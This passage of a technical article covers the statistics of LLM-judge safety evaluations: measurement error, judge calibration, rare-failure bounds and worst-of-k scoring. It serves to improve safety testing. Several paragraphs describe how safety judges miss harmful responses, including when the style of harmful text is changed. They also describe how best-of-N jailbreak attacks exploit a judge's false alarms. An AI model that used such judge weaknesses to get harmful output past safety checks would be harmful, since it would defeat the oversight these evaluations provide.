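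If the universe scores in the example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, only about one pair of target models in five differs by 1.75 points or more. A test with a respectable-looking coefficient of 0.714 therefore can't reliably separate most pairs.

Anand recommends reporting the MDD first because, like a standard error in score points, it doesn't depend on the variance between systems (σ²<sub>M</sub>). In Anand's data, the interval for the MDD was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the uncertainty in σ²<sub>M</sub> exceeded 100%.

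However, if two target models really differ by exactly 1.75 points, the smallest detectable difference under this formula, the observed gap will exceed 1.75 only half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a stricter definition that includes statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. For 80% power, 2.80 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and the smallest detectable difference for the original design rises to 2.5 points.

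In that paper's worked example, taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Evaluators who use a judge shouldn't expect as large a reduction, because the paper's method accounts for error from the choice of questions and from randomness in the answers, but not from judges. In the D study above, ten runs per scenario would lower the MDD only from 1.75 to 1.62, since most of the error comes from the judge.

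### Measured ceilings on general benchmarks

Anand's study is the largest test of these ideas so far, with 350,000 judgments, though its questions were general, not about safety. Judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the study estimated the ceiling for four sets of questions, once with all nine judges and once with the six current ones. The table also gives the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.80 with 30 questions.

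| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Questions screened by Anand | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The 95% interval for a single current judge's ceiling on MT-Bench runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could easily be above 0.80. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to support Anand's conclusion that such a judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

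Changing the scoring method had a large effect at no extra cost per judge call. Anand first scored all the question sets with one generic rubric, then rescored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. (This 0.798 comes from a separate analysis with eight judges and matches the figure in the table by coincidence.) Anand made the three changes together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Reference answers are also harder to write for safety conduct than for mathematics, so a safety rubric may gain less.

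Pairwise comparison nearly removed the ceiling. Judges chose the better of two answers, one from the system and one from a fixed baseline model, and the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Only 11 systems had complete data, but the interval's lower limit is still above every ceiling in the table. Judges apparently agree much more on which of two answers is better than on whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4.

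In pairwise judging, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this bias. Pairwise judging also needs many questions, because each comparison yields only a win or a loss. Even with both orders, the MDD was 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions and one judge, and 10.1 with 500 questions. For safety, a further drawback is that a preference shows which target model behaved better but not whether either behaved acceptably.

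Another way to raise the ceiling is to choose questions on which systems differ. Anand's screened set contains 38 of 71 candidate questions, chosen because five pilot systems scored very differently on them. The variance between systems was about ten times that of MT-Bench, but the ranking of systems also varied more from question to question, which cancelled part of the gain. Safety evaluators can screen scenarios the same way when they want to rank target models. They shouldn't then quote the average as a typical rate of bad conduct, because they have removed the scenarios in which the models behaved alike.

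All these figures depend on which systems are in the study. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to differences between systems on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. A single judge would put two adjacent models in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, barely better than chance. A D study for comparing leading models therefore needs σ²<sub>M</sub> estimated from leading models.

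Anand also collected published claims of improvement. The 17 that used MT-Bench had a median gain of 0.17 points, and all were smaller than the benchmark's MDD of 0.54 points with all 80 questions. That MDD assumes the nine-judge panel and the generic rubric, both of which raise it. A paper that claims an improvement only according to its own judge can use a lower MDD. The comparison is a good reason to doubt small gains, but it doesn't show that all 17 were illusory.

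### Which conclusions carry over

Whatever the rubric or subject, a ceiling follows algebraically if judges are a random facet and differ at all in which target models they favor. It also follows that returns diminish steeply near the ceiling and that, for a fixed number of conversations, new scenarios are better than repeated runs.

The ceiling depends on the data, and so does whether adding judges or adding questions helps more. Anand's advice to add judges before questions would have been wrong for PISA, where raters followed careful scoring rules and hardly differed. In Verhelst's Australian figures, adding a second rater raises the correlation between two sittings from 0.793 to 0.805, while doubling the number of questions raises it to 0.884.

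In Messing's D study of safety data from AILuminate responses, the judges mattered most. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the projected standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeated calls cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only a further 5%. Replacing some of the prompts with more varied judges would have cut the error by 9% at no extra cost. Like Messing's variance shares, these projections apply to the average safe rate, not to comparisons between target models.

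Costs also differ between kinds of test. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes questions as cheap and raters as expensive, which is true when people score a benchmark. In a Petri audit, generating a conversation usually costs more than judging it. According to Meridian Labs, the auditor typically uses the most tokens, while each additional judge reads a finished transcript once. Anand's budget calculations give every judgment the same cost. On MT-Bench, the best design for 120 judgments per system was 30 questions with four judges, and for 1,080 it was 108 questions with ten judges. If a new conversation costs more than an extra judgment, the best design has even more judges per conversation. Anand also found that calling each judge once was best at every budget, but this result doesn't apply to repeated runs, because the study repeated only the scoring of the same answer.

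### Decisions against a threshold

When a developer compares a score with a fixed limit, three more components count as error. Suppose the scenario component is 0.80, the judge component 0.40 and the scenario × judge component 0.10. With 20 scenarios, one run and one judge, they add

0.80/20 + 0.40/1 + 0.10/20 = 0.445

to the relative error variance of 0.40. The absolute error variance is 0.845, and Φ is 1.00 / 1.845, or 0.542, compared with an Eρ² of 0.714. With one judge, Φ can never exceed 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.40), or 0.606. Three judges would give 0.719 with the same 20 scenarios. Calibrating the judge's strictness against human scores is another way to reduce this error.

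The standard error is √0.845, or 0.92 points. If the limit is 3.0 and errors follow a bell curve, a target model with a universe score of 2.7 will fail 37% of the time, and one with a universe score of 3.4 will pass 33% of the time. A cautious developer can add a margin by requiring an observed average below 3.0 − 1.645 × 0.92, or about 1.5, so that a model whose universe score is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This protects against unsafe releases, but with a test this imprecise it also rejects most of the models that deserve to pass. The acceptable model at 2.7, for example, would pass only 9% of the time.

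The coefficient has to describe the design used to make the decision. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* warns that a scoring program's coefficient can be strong for its whole set of scoring configurations but fall well below the usual standards once the program adopts just one of them. A developer who tests with three judges and then monitors releases with one should report the coefficient for one judge.

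For a specific limit λ, the standard formula is

Φ(λ) = [σ²<sub>M</sub> + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²<sub>M</sub> + (μ − λ)² + σ²(absolute)],

where μ is the average over all the target models. If that average equals the limit, Φ(λ) is 0.542. If it is two points away, Φ(λ) is 5.00 / 5.845, or 0.855, although the test is no more precise.

Φ(λ) is not the probability of a correct decision, though it can be mistaken for one. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* compared the two for answers scored on ten criteria. With a pass mark of six, the judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 90.0% of the answers, while Φ(λ) was 0.516. Even an error-free scorer would have had a Φ(λ) of only 0.541, because the index treats the ten criteria as a sample and counts the difference that other criteria would make as error.

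The study recommends comparing the judge's decisions with trusted answers and reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Its judge accepted 10.4% of the points absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its mistakes helped answers pass. In a safety gate, this bias would be much more worrying than the same number of wrong rejections.

### Rare severe failures

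An average says little about conduct that is very rare and very harmful, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. Suppose a target model does this in none of 100 independent runs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> = 0.0295.

A failure rate just under 3% is therefore compatible with the clean result at the 95% level. For *n* runs with no failures, the upper bound is close to 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *SignalCount* (2026), a method for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses the same reasoning at the 90% level, where the bound is about 2.3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with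 the warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

The 100 runs must be independent draws from the situations the claim covers. Five runs of each of 20 scenarios don't meet this requirement. If a target model either always or never fails in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and 20 scenarios without a failure give an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. The judge must also recognize failures. If it misses one in five, the bound for 100 independent runs rises from 3.0% to 3.7%.

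Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Rates this low matter to developers because a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would fail about 100 times in a million, but has a 99% chance of completing a 100-run test without a failure.

Several methods try to estimate rare failures with fewer runs. A prompt that gets a harmless answer once may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for each of several hundred prompts, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend the line to predict the probability for the riskiest prompt among many thousands. In tests on two Claude 3 and 3.5 models and their base versions, the prediction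 was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecast assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the test did, and because it is based on only ten values, a different sample of prompts can change it considerably.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the related formula 1 − *p*ⁿ for the chance that at least one of *n* future prompts is riskier than some threshold, where *p* is the share of prompts below that threshold. If 1% of prompts are above it, a set of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

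*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by deliberately making failures more common. The method measures how safety training changed the probabilities of a model's words, uses that change to make the model fail more often, and then extrapolates back to the failure rate in its normal state. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labeled runs and a lightweight scan of unlabeled ones, the method estimated rates near 1 in 100,000. It needs the model's word probabilities and a record of how safety training altered them, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

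All these methods are for finding a known kind of failure. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 200 runs produced four kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimate is 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds for this probability that remain valid even if the evaluator checks after every run and stops whenever the bound is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound requires the evaluator to fix the number of runs in advance.

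### The worst of several runs

A single severe failure can matter more than many good answers, so evaluators sometimes run each scenario several times and keep the worst score, as Petri allows. Scoring models this way can reverse their ranking.

Suppose Model A scores 3 in every run of a scenario. Model B scores 1 in 90% of runs and 9 in the other 10%. Their long-run averages are 3.0 and 1.8 however many runs there are, but the expected worst score depends on the number of runs:

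| Runs | Model A, expected worst score | Model B, expected worst score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Model B is safer on average but more dangerous when judged by the worst of three or more runs. The average describes the typical conversation, while the worst of ten runs describes what a persistent user could get by trying ten times.

Worst scores are therefore comparable only between target models with the same number of runs. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), which uses a scale where low scores are bad, reports that taking the worst of ten answers instead of a single answer lowered the most stable model's score by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B by two-thirds.

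Taking the worst score also selects for scoring mistakes, because a judge's overly harsh scores are no longer averaged with overly lenient ones. Messing gives a formula for the opposite case, a developer who submits several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are versions. In the D study above, run and residual variation within a scenario have a combined standard deviation of √1.30, or 1.14 points. The expected maximum of five draws is 1.16, so the worst of five scores would be about 1.3 points above the average through chance alone.

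For pass/fail data, an evaluator can avoid the problem of unequal numbers of runs by estimating the chance of at least one failure in a fixed number of runs, *k*. If a target model fails with probability *p* in each run, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of this kind of probability, which is the share of all possible groups of *k* observed runs that contain at least one event. With one failure in ten runs, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate is 0.50. Putting the observed 10% into the formula would give 0.41, and this shortcut underestimates the probability on average.

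The evaluator must also know which extreme is cautious. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports both the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in *k* attempts and the share it passes every time. The first is an optimistic measure of ability. A safety evaluator wants the second, because the first would credit a target model that behaved well once and badly in every other run. In *Claw-Eval*, rankings on the second measure changed little when the researchers moved the pass mark slightly, but changed more when they moved it a long way, so the evaluator should fix the pass mark along with *k*.

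The D-study formulas predict the error of averages, so they don't apply to a worst score. An evaluator who wants to report the worst of five runs should treat the worst score from each set of five as a single observation and collect several sets per scenario to estimate how much that score varies by chance.

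## Using language models and people as raters

Examination boards train their markers on sample scripts until they apply roughly the same standard, but language-model judges usually get only a rubric. One judge tends to give the same transcript nearly the same score every time, but another judge, or the next version of the first, may give it a very different score.

The most detailed measurements of this come from essay marking rather than safety. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges from four developers scored 2,377 school essays, at least three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained people had marked each one.

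### Consistent judges with different standards

On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because it stays the same if a judge takes 100 points off every essay.

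The variance components for the Brazilian essays were:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge (strictness) | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |

With these components, one score from a randomly chosen judge is typically 98 points away from the average over all such judges. Calling the same judge an unlimited number of times reduces this error only to 88 points, while calling three different judges once each reduces it to 57. But the 12 judges together averaged nearly 90 points below the human scores, so the average from a larger panel of similar judges would still be too low by human standards.

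The main study used a temperature of 0.7. Setting it to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated calls, depending on the judge, but changed average strictness by no more than 9 points. A judge at temperature zero can therefore look almost perfectly reliable and still be as far from the human standard as before.

Trained people differ much less in strictness than the model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart. Some of this difference is expected, because the widest gap among 11 judges will normally exceed the gap between two people. But the standard deviation of strictness, which allows for the number of raters, was still 8 to 15 times larger for the judges.

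The human scores for the Brazilian essays come from practice websites that publish one score per essay and don't identify the markers, so nobody knows how strict those markers were. This makes it uncertain how far each judge is from a proper human standard, but it doesn't affect the 219-point spread between judges.

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* reports that Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4,315 essays. Language models were adequate for ranking essays but less reliable for judging them against a fixed standard. This fits the distinction between relative and absolute error, since a rater's strictness cancels out when essays are ranked but not when they are compared with a threshold.

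### What happens when the judge changes

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. Their direction varied even within the Sonnet family, so an evaluator can't predict whether an update will make a judge stricter. If a school switched judges from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would score 133 points lower, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

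A safety team has the same problem when it compares a new target model's scores with those published for the previous model. If the judge has changed in the meantime, part of the difference may come from that change. The team can avoid this by having the new judge rescore the old transcripts.

The study used judges hosted on Amazon's cloud platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes in how the platform runs the models. The provider of one judge, Sonnet 4, also classed it as a legacy model and closed access before the English essays were scored. An evaluator can compare an old judge with a new one only while both are available.

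### Calibrating a judge

The remedy is an anchor set, a fixed set of transcripts with trusted human scores:

1. Collect transcripts from the kinds of scenarios and target models that the evaluation will use, covering the full range of conduct on each dimension. If nearly all of them deserve a 1, they can't show how the judge treats serious misconduct.
2. Have at least two trained people score each transcript independently. Then have the judge score the same transcripts with the final rubric and settings.
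3. Subtract the average human score from the judge's average to get the judge's offset, and subtract this offset from the judge's later averages. Check the correction on human-scored transcripts that played no part in calculating it.
4. Pin the judge to a dated version if the provider offers one, and record the version with every score.
5. Rescore the anchor set on a regular schedule, and whenever the judge, its settings or the rubric changes. Calculate a new offset before comparing scores from before and after the change.

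This kind of correction reduced the judges' typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors. Fitting a straight line, which also corrects a judge that uses too much or too little of the scale, reduced the typical error to 154 points, but the difference from the simple offset was within the uncertainty. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178 points, because it had too few anchors.

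The remaining error is large because an offset can't correct a judge's disagreements about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

An overly strict judge errs mostly by failing safe models. Correcting its average score lets more safe models pass, but also more unsafe ones, and a safety team should look closely at that increase. Calibration is still useful because it relates the threshold to human ratings, but the developer may need to move the threshold afterwards to keep wrong passes rare.

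The offset may also vary with the quality of the work. Judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the human marker happened to underrate some of the essays with very low human scores. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by sorting them by one human rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern persisted in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in another.

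On a safety rubric, the offset almost certainly varies with severity, because even a lenient judge can't score a harmless transcript below 1. Separate offsets for mild, moderate and severe conduct are therefore better, if each group has enough anchors.

Detecting a change in the judge takes fewer transcripts than one might expect, because the evaluator can compare the two versions transcript by transcript. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100. For 80% power, the approximate number of anchors is

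*n* = (2.80 × SD / smallest shift that matters)²,

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores for the same transcript. On a 10-point rubric with an SD of 1.0, detecting a shift of 0.3 points takes about 87 transcripts.

In the earlier threshold example with 20 scenarios and one judge, perfectly correcting for the judge's strictness would raise Φ from 0.542 to 0.69. It would not change Eρ² or the one-judge ceiling, because a single offset doesn't remove a judge's favoritism toward particular target models.

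### The many-facet Rasch model

Variance components show how much judges differ in general. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, estimates how strict each individual judge is. For a safety rubric on which higher scores mean worse conduct, it can be written as

ln(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ<sub>t</sub> − δ<sub>d</sub> + α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>,

where P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the judge gives a score of *k* and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the score just below it. The four terms on the right are:

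- θ<sub>t</sub>, how bad the conduct in transcript *t* is
- δ<sub>d</sub>, how hard it is to get a high score on dimension *d*
- α<sub>j</sub>, the strictness of judge *j*
- τ<sub>k</sub>, how hard it is to move from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*.

In exams, where high marks are good, α<sub>j</sub> has a minus sign because a strict marker makes a high mark less likely.

Suppose θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for the step from 5 to 6. A judge of average strictness (α = 0) choosing between those two scores has a 62% probability of giving the 6. The probability is 82% for a strict judge (α = 1) and 38% for a lenient one (α = −1).

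The model is most useful when different raters score different transcripts. If 20 people each read 40 of 400 transcripts, a transcript's average depends partly on whether it went to strict raters. The model can adjust for this as long as the raters' sets of transcripts overlap enough to link all the raters. When every judge scores every transcript, simple averages do nearly as well. In Sunkavalli's complete data, two Rasch programs and the raw averages all ranked the judges in the same order of strictness. Variance components are still better for deciding how many scenarios, runs and judges to use.

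Rasch models can also reveal faults in the rating scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already rated comments from the same collection. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median person, so they were stricter in the sense used here.

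That average combined opposite tendencies. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but mostly less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Correcting each model with a single offset would have made one of these errors worse. A safety rubric also mixes general impressions with specific acts, so each dimension needs its own calibration.

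On the dehumanization, violence and genocide questions, the estimated thresholds (τ) were also out of order, which suggests that the models weren't using the five answers as five increasing steps. The usual fix is to merge some of the answers. The models still agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so high agreement doesn't show that a 5 means more than a 4.

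Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to flag content, though the change was statistically clear for only four. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. The order of the dimensions in a judge's instructions can therefore affect its ratings, so the evaluator should keep it fixed.

The basic model assumes that a judge's scores for the same transcript are independent once the four terms are known. Scores that a judge gives in a single pass usually violate this assumption because of halo, so Sunkavalli used the model only as a description. *Skewed Score* (2025) proposes a more flexible alternative, Bayesian regression models that jointly estimate the target models' performance and the judges' biases, such as favoring long answers or their own output. Its examples use simulated data, so they show how the method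 works but not how large these biases are in practice.

### Rubric wording in a safety evaluation

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how much a judge's leniency depends on the rubric. It adapts Petri's auditor to chatbots that offer emotional support. A judge scores the conversations on 19 measures, such as recognizing a crisis, from 1 to 10, where higher is better. Three target models each had one conversation per measure, 57 in total.

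Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every conversation with two rubrics. The standard rubric describes the conduct that earns a score of 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 or 9–10. The strict rubric replaces the overall judgment with five pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one question about the user's immediate safety. It converts the share of criteria passed to a score out of 10.

| Target model | Sonnet 4.6, standard rubric | Sonnet 4.6, strict rubric | GPT-5.4, standard rubric |
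|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 | 8.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 | 7.47 |

Switching to the strict rubric lowered the overall average by 1.35 points, while switching to the second judge lowered it by 0.46. The strict rubric also put Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5, whereas the second judge kept the original order. The rubric's effect varied across measures, with ten falling by at least a point and five rising.

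The second judge, GPT-5.4, scored GPT-5.5 only 0.16 points lower than Sonnet did, but it scored the other two models about 0.6 points lower. The smaller gap could reflect favoritism toward a model from the same developer, although 19 conversations per model are too few to establish that.

They are also too few to show which model is safest. When Chacón Sartori repeated the whole test five times, Opus 4.7's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. The comparison between rubrics is more reliable because both were applied to the same transcripts.

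A stricter rubric isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate small check, two psychologists compared conversations from two other chatbots. A different judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same conversations, and its preferences matched one psychologist's in 76% of 21 comparisons and the other's in 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other in only 47% of 17 comparisons. There were too few comparisons, and the experts agreed too little, to tell which rubric is closer to good clinical judgment.

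### Missed failures and false alarms

A judge can rank target models correctly and still miss dangerous behavior. Gautam and colleagues took transcripts that GPT-5 had graded as critical or high-severity failures and counted how often smaller judges graded them as low severity or a pass. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so for 44% of them. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it graded them again.

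These figures use the ratings of a stronger model, GPT-5, as the standard instead of human judgment, so they exclude failures that GPT-5 misses. Even so, 44% is far too high for a judge that decides which transcripts people review. If 20% of transcripts contain serious failures, the judge would mark serious failures as minor or harmless in nearly 9 of every 100 transcripts.

False alarms are a bigger problem when someone is searching for failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other safety judges often did little better than guessing.

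The "coin flip" in the title describes only four judges on a filtered set of responses, not judges in general. The researchers left out every response that the first judge labeled safe, which removed most of the obvious refusals and kept the cases that other judges were most likely to get wrong. The four judges were specialized safety classifiers, some built on old models, rather than the leading general-purpose models that now score most audits.

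The result is still a serious reason for caution about attacks that make many attempts. One method in the study, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and picks the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

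*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that general-purpose models prompted to act as judges recognize refusals well but overrate the harm of empty promises, such as a reply that announces a step-by-step guide and then stops. A response's style can also lead judges to miss harm. When Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of harmful responses in *Know Thy Judge*, a judge's rate of missed harm rose by as much as 24 percentage points.

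If people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, the evaluator can correct the reported failure rate:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*),

where *f* is the share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags and *m* is the share of harmful ones that it misses. If the judge flags 8% of transcripts, with *f* = 3% and *m* = 20%, the corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.77, or 6.5%. The correction works only if the two error rates also hold for the new transcripts, and the effects of attacks and style show that they may not. Each target model and type of attack may need its own sample.

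Judges also agree more reliably on some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether responses were safe. For English-language requests involving violence and similar harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. For advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance.

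Raw agreement can be high just because one answer is common. If two judges each call 95% of responses safe at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. In this case, the judges also disagreed because Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all, while the others mostly accepted it. The judges applied different definitions of safety, so the evaluator has to clarify the rubric rather than average their ratings.

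More specific questions can produce much better agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether responses contained a particular violation named in the rubric. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 among the people. The test covered only 90 responses, but it shows that a judge can come close to human consistency when the question is narrow.

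### Disagreement among people

Human scores are the usual standard for calibrating judges, but people disagree about safety too. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. In one part, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke unsafe replies. The organizers recruited roughly equal numbers of raters from each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity.

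Among 104 of these raters, Asian raters judged 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and everyone else 33.9%. Age and gender made little difference. The gap between Asian and white raters was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it rests on only 21 Asian and 25 white raters, despite the 36,400 judgments. The gap also varied by topic, so it doesn't show that one group is stricter about everything.

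One view is that each conversation has one correct safety rating, that differences between raters are measurement error, and that better training and clearer instructions would reduce it. The opposing view is that people with different experiences can sincerely disagree about what is harmful, and that averaging their ratings hides the judgment of whichever groups are in the minority. The DICES paper presents ratings from many people per conversation to make such differences visible, but says that more work is needed to tell sincere disagreement from mistakes, poor task design and unclear conversations.

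Both explanations can be partly true, and an evaluator can test for each. Asking the same people to rate some conversations again shows how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistent rating. Clarifying the definition shows how much comes from misunderstanding it. *GRASP* (2023) provides a framework for testing whether, in the remaining disagreement, people agree more within their groups than across them. If a consistent group difference remains after these checks, it is hard to justify treating it as error.

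Generalizability theory can handle differences between groups of raters in two ways, and the evaluator must decide which to use. The first treats raters as interchangeable and counts group differences as error. The second treats the groups as a fixed facet, with individual raters as a random facet within each group, and reports the group averages separately. The second approach suits dimensions such as offensiveness, where the people affected may reasonably set different limits. It makes less sense for judging whether a reply contains working instructions for a weapon, which is largely a factual question that calls for expert raters.

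Who scores the anchor set affects calibration. If only the white DICES raters had scored it, the share of conversations rated unsafe would have been 28.7%, compared with about 34% for the full group of 104, and a judge calibrated to those scores would have reproduced the lower figure. Evaluators should therefore publish who scored the anchors and how many people scored each one.

Using more human raters helps offset their individual inconsistency. In simulations based on the DICES ratings, average reliability was 62.2% for teams of three and 70.3% for teams of ten. More diverse teams were also more reliable, but they tended to be larger, so the simulations don't show how much diversity itself contributed.

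### Why a reliability coefficient is not a grade for the judge

A high coefficient does not necessarily mean that a judge is good, particularly because some coefficients are calculated without comparing the judge's scores to human scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers against ten criteria. KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for the judge's scores and 0.523 for the correct scores.

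The judge's coefficient of 0.522 was low mainly because the answers didn't differ enough in overall quality. A perfect judge would also have had a mediocre coefficient on those answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with twice the error rate of another could get practically the same coefficient if it scored a more varied set of answers.

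Mistakes can even raise the coefficient. If Haiku's errors had been random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Its actual errors tended to cluster in the same answers, where they looked like real differences in quality. A safety judge that scores a transcript too leniently on every criterion because its tone is polite would have the same effect.

Eρ² and Φ for target models also depend on how much the models differ. Testing the judge directly still requires comparing its scores with trusted ones and reporting false alarms and missed failures for each dimension. If a coefficient is low, calculating it from the trusted scores shows how much of the low value comes from the material being rated. Varying the wording of the judge's instructions reveals another part of its error.

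## The reliability of dimension profiles and overall scores

A rubric with many dimensions gives each target model a profile, which is its set of scores on those dimensions. Some readers compare scores within a profile, for example to see whether a model deceives users more than it flatters them. Others want a single overall score, usually an average. The difference between two scores, or the average of all of them, may be less reliable than the scores themselves, because its reliability depends on whether the errors in those scores are correlated.

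### A covariance matrix for each source

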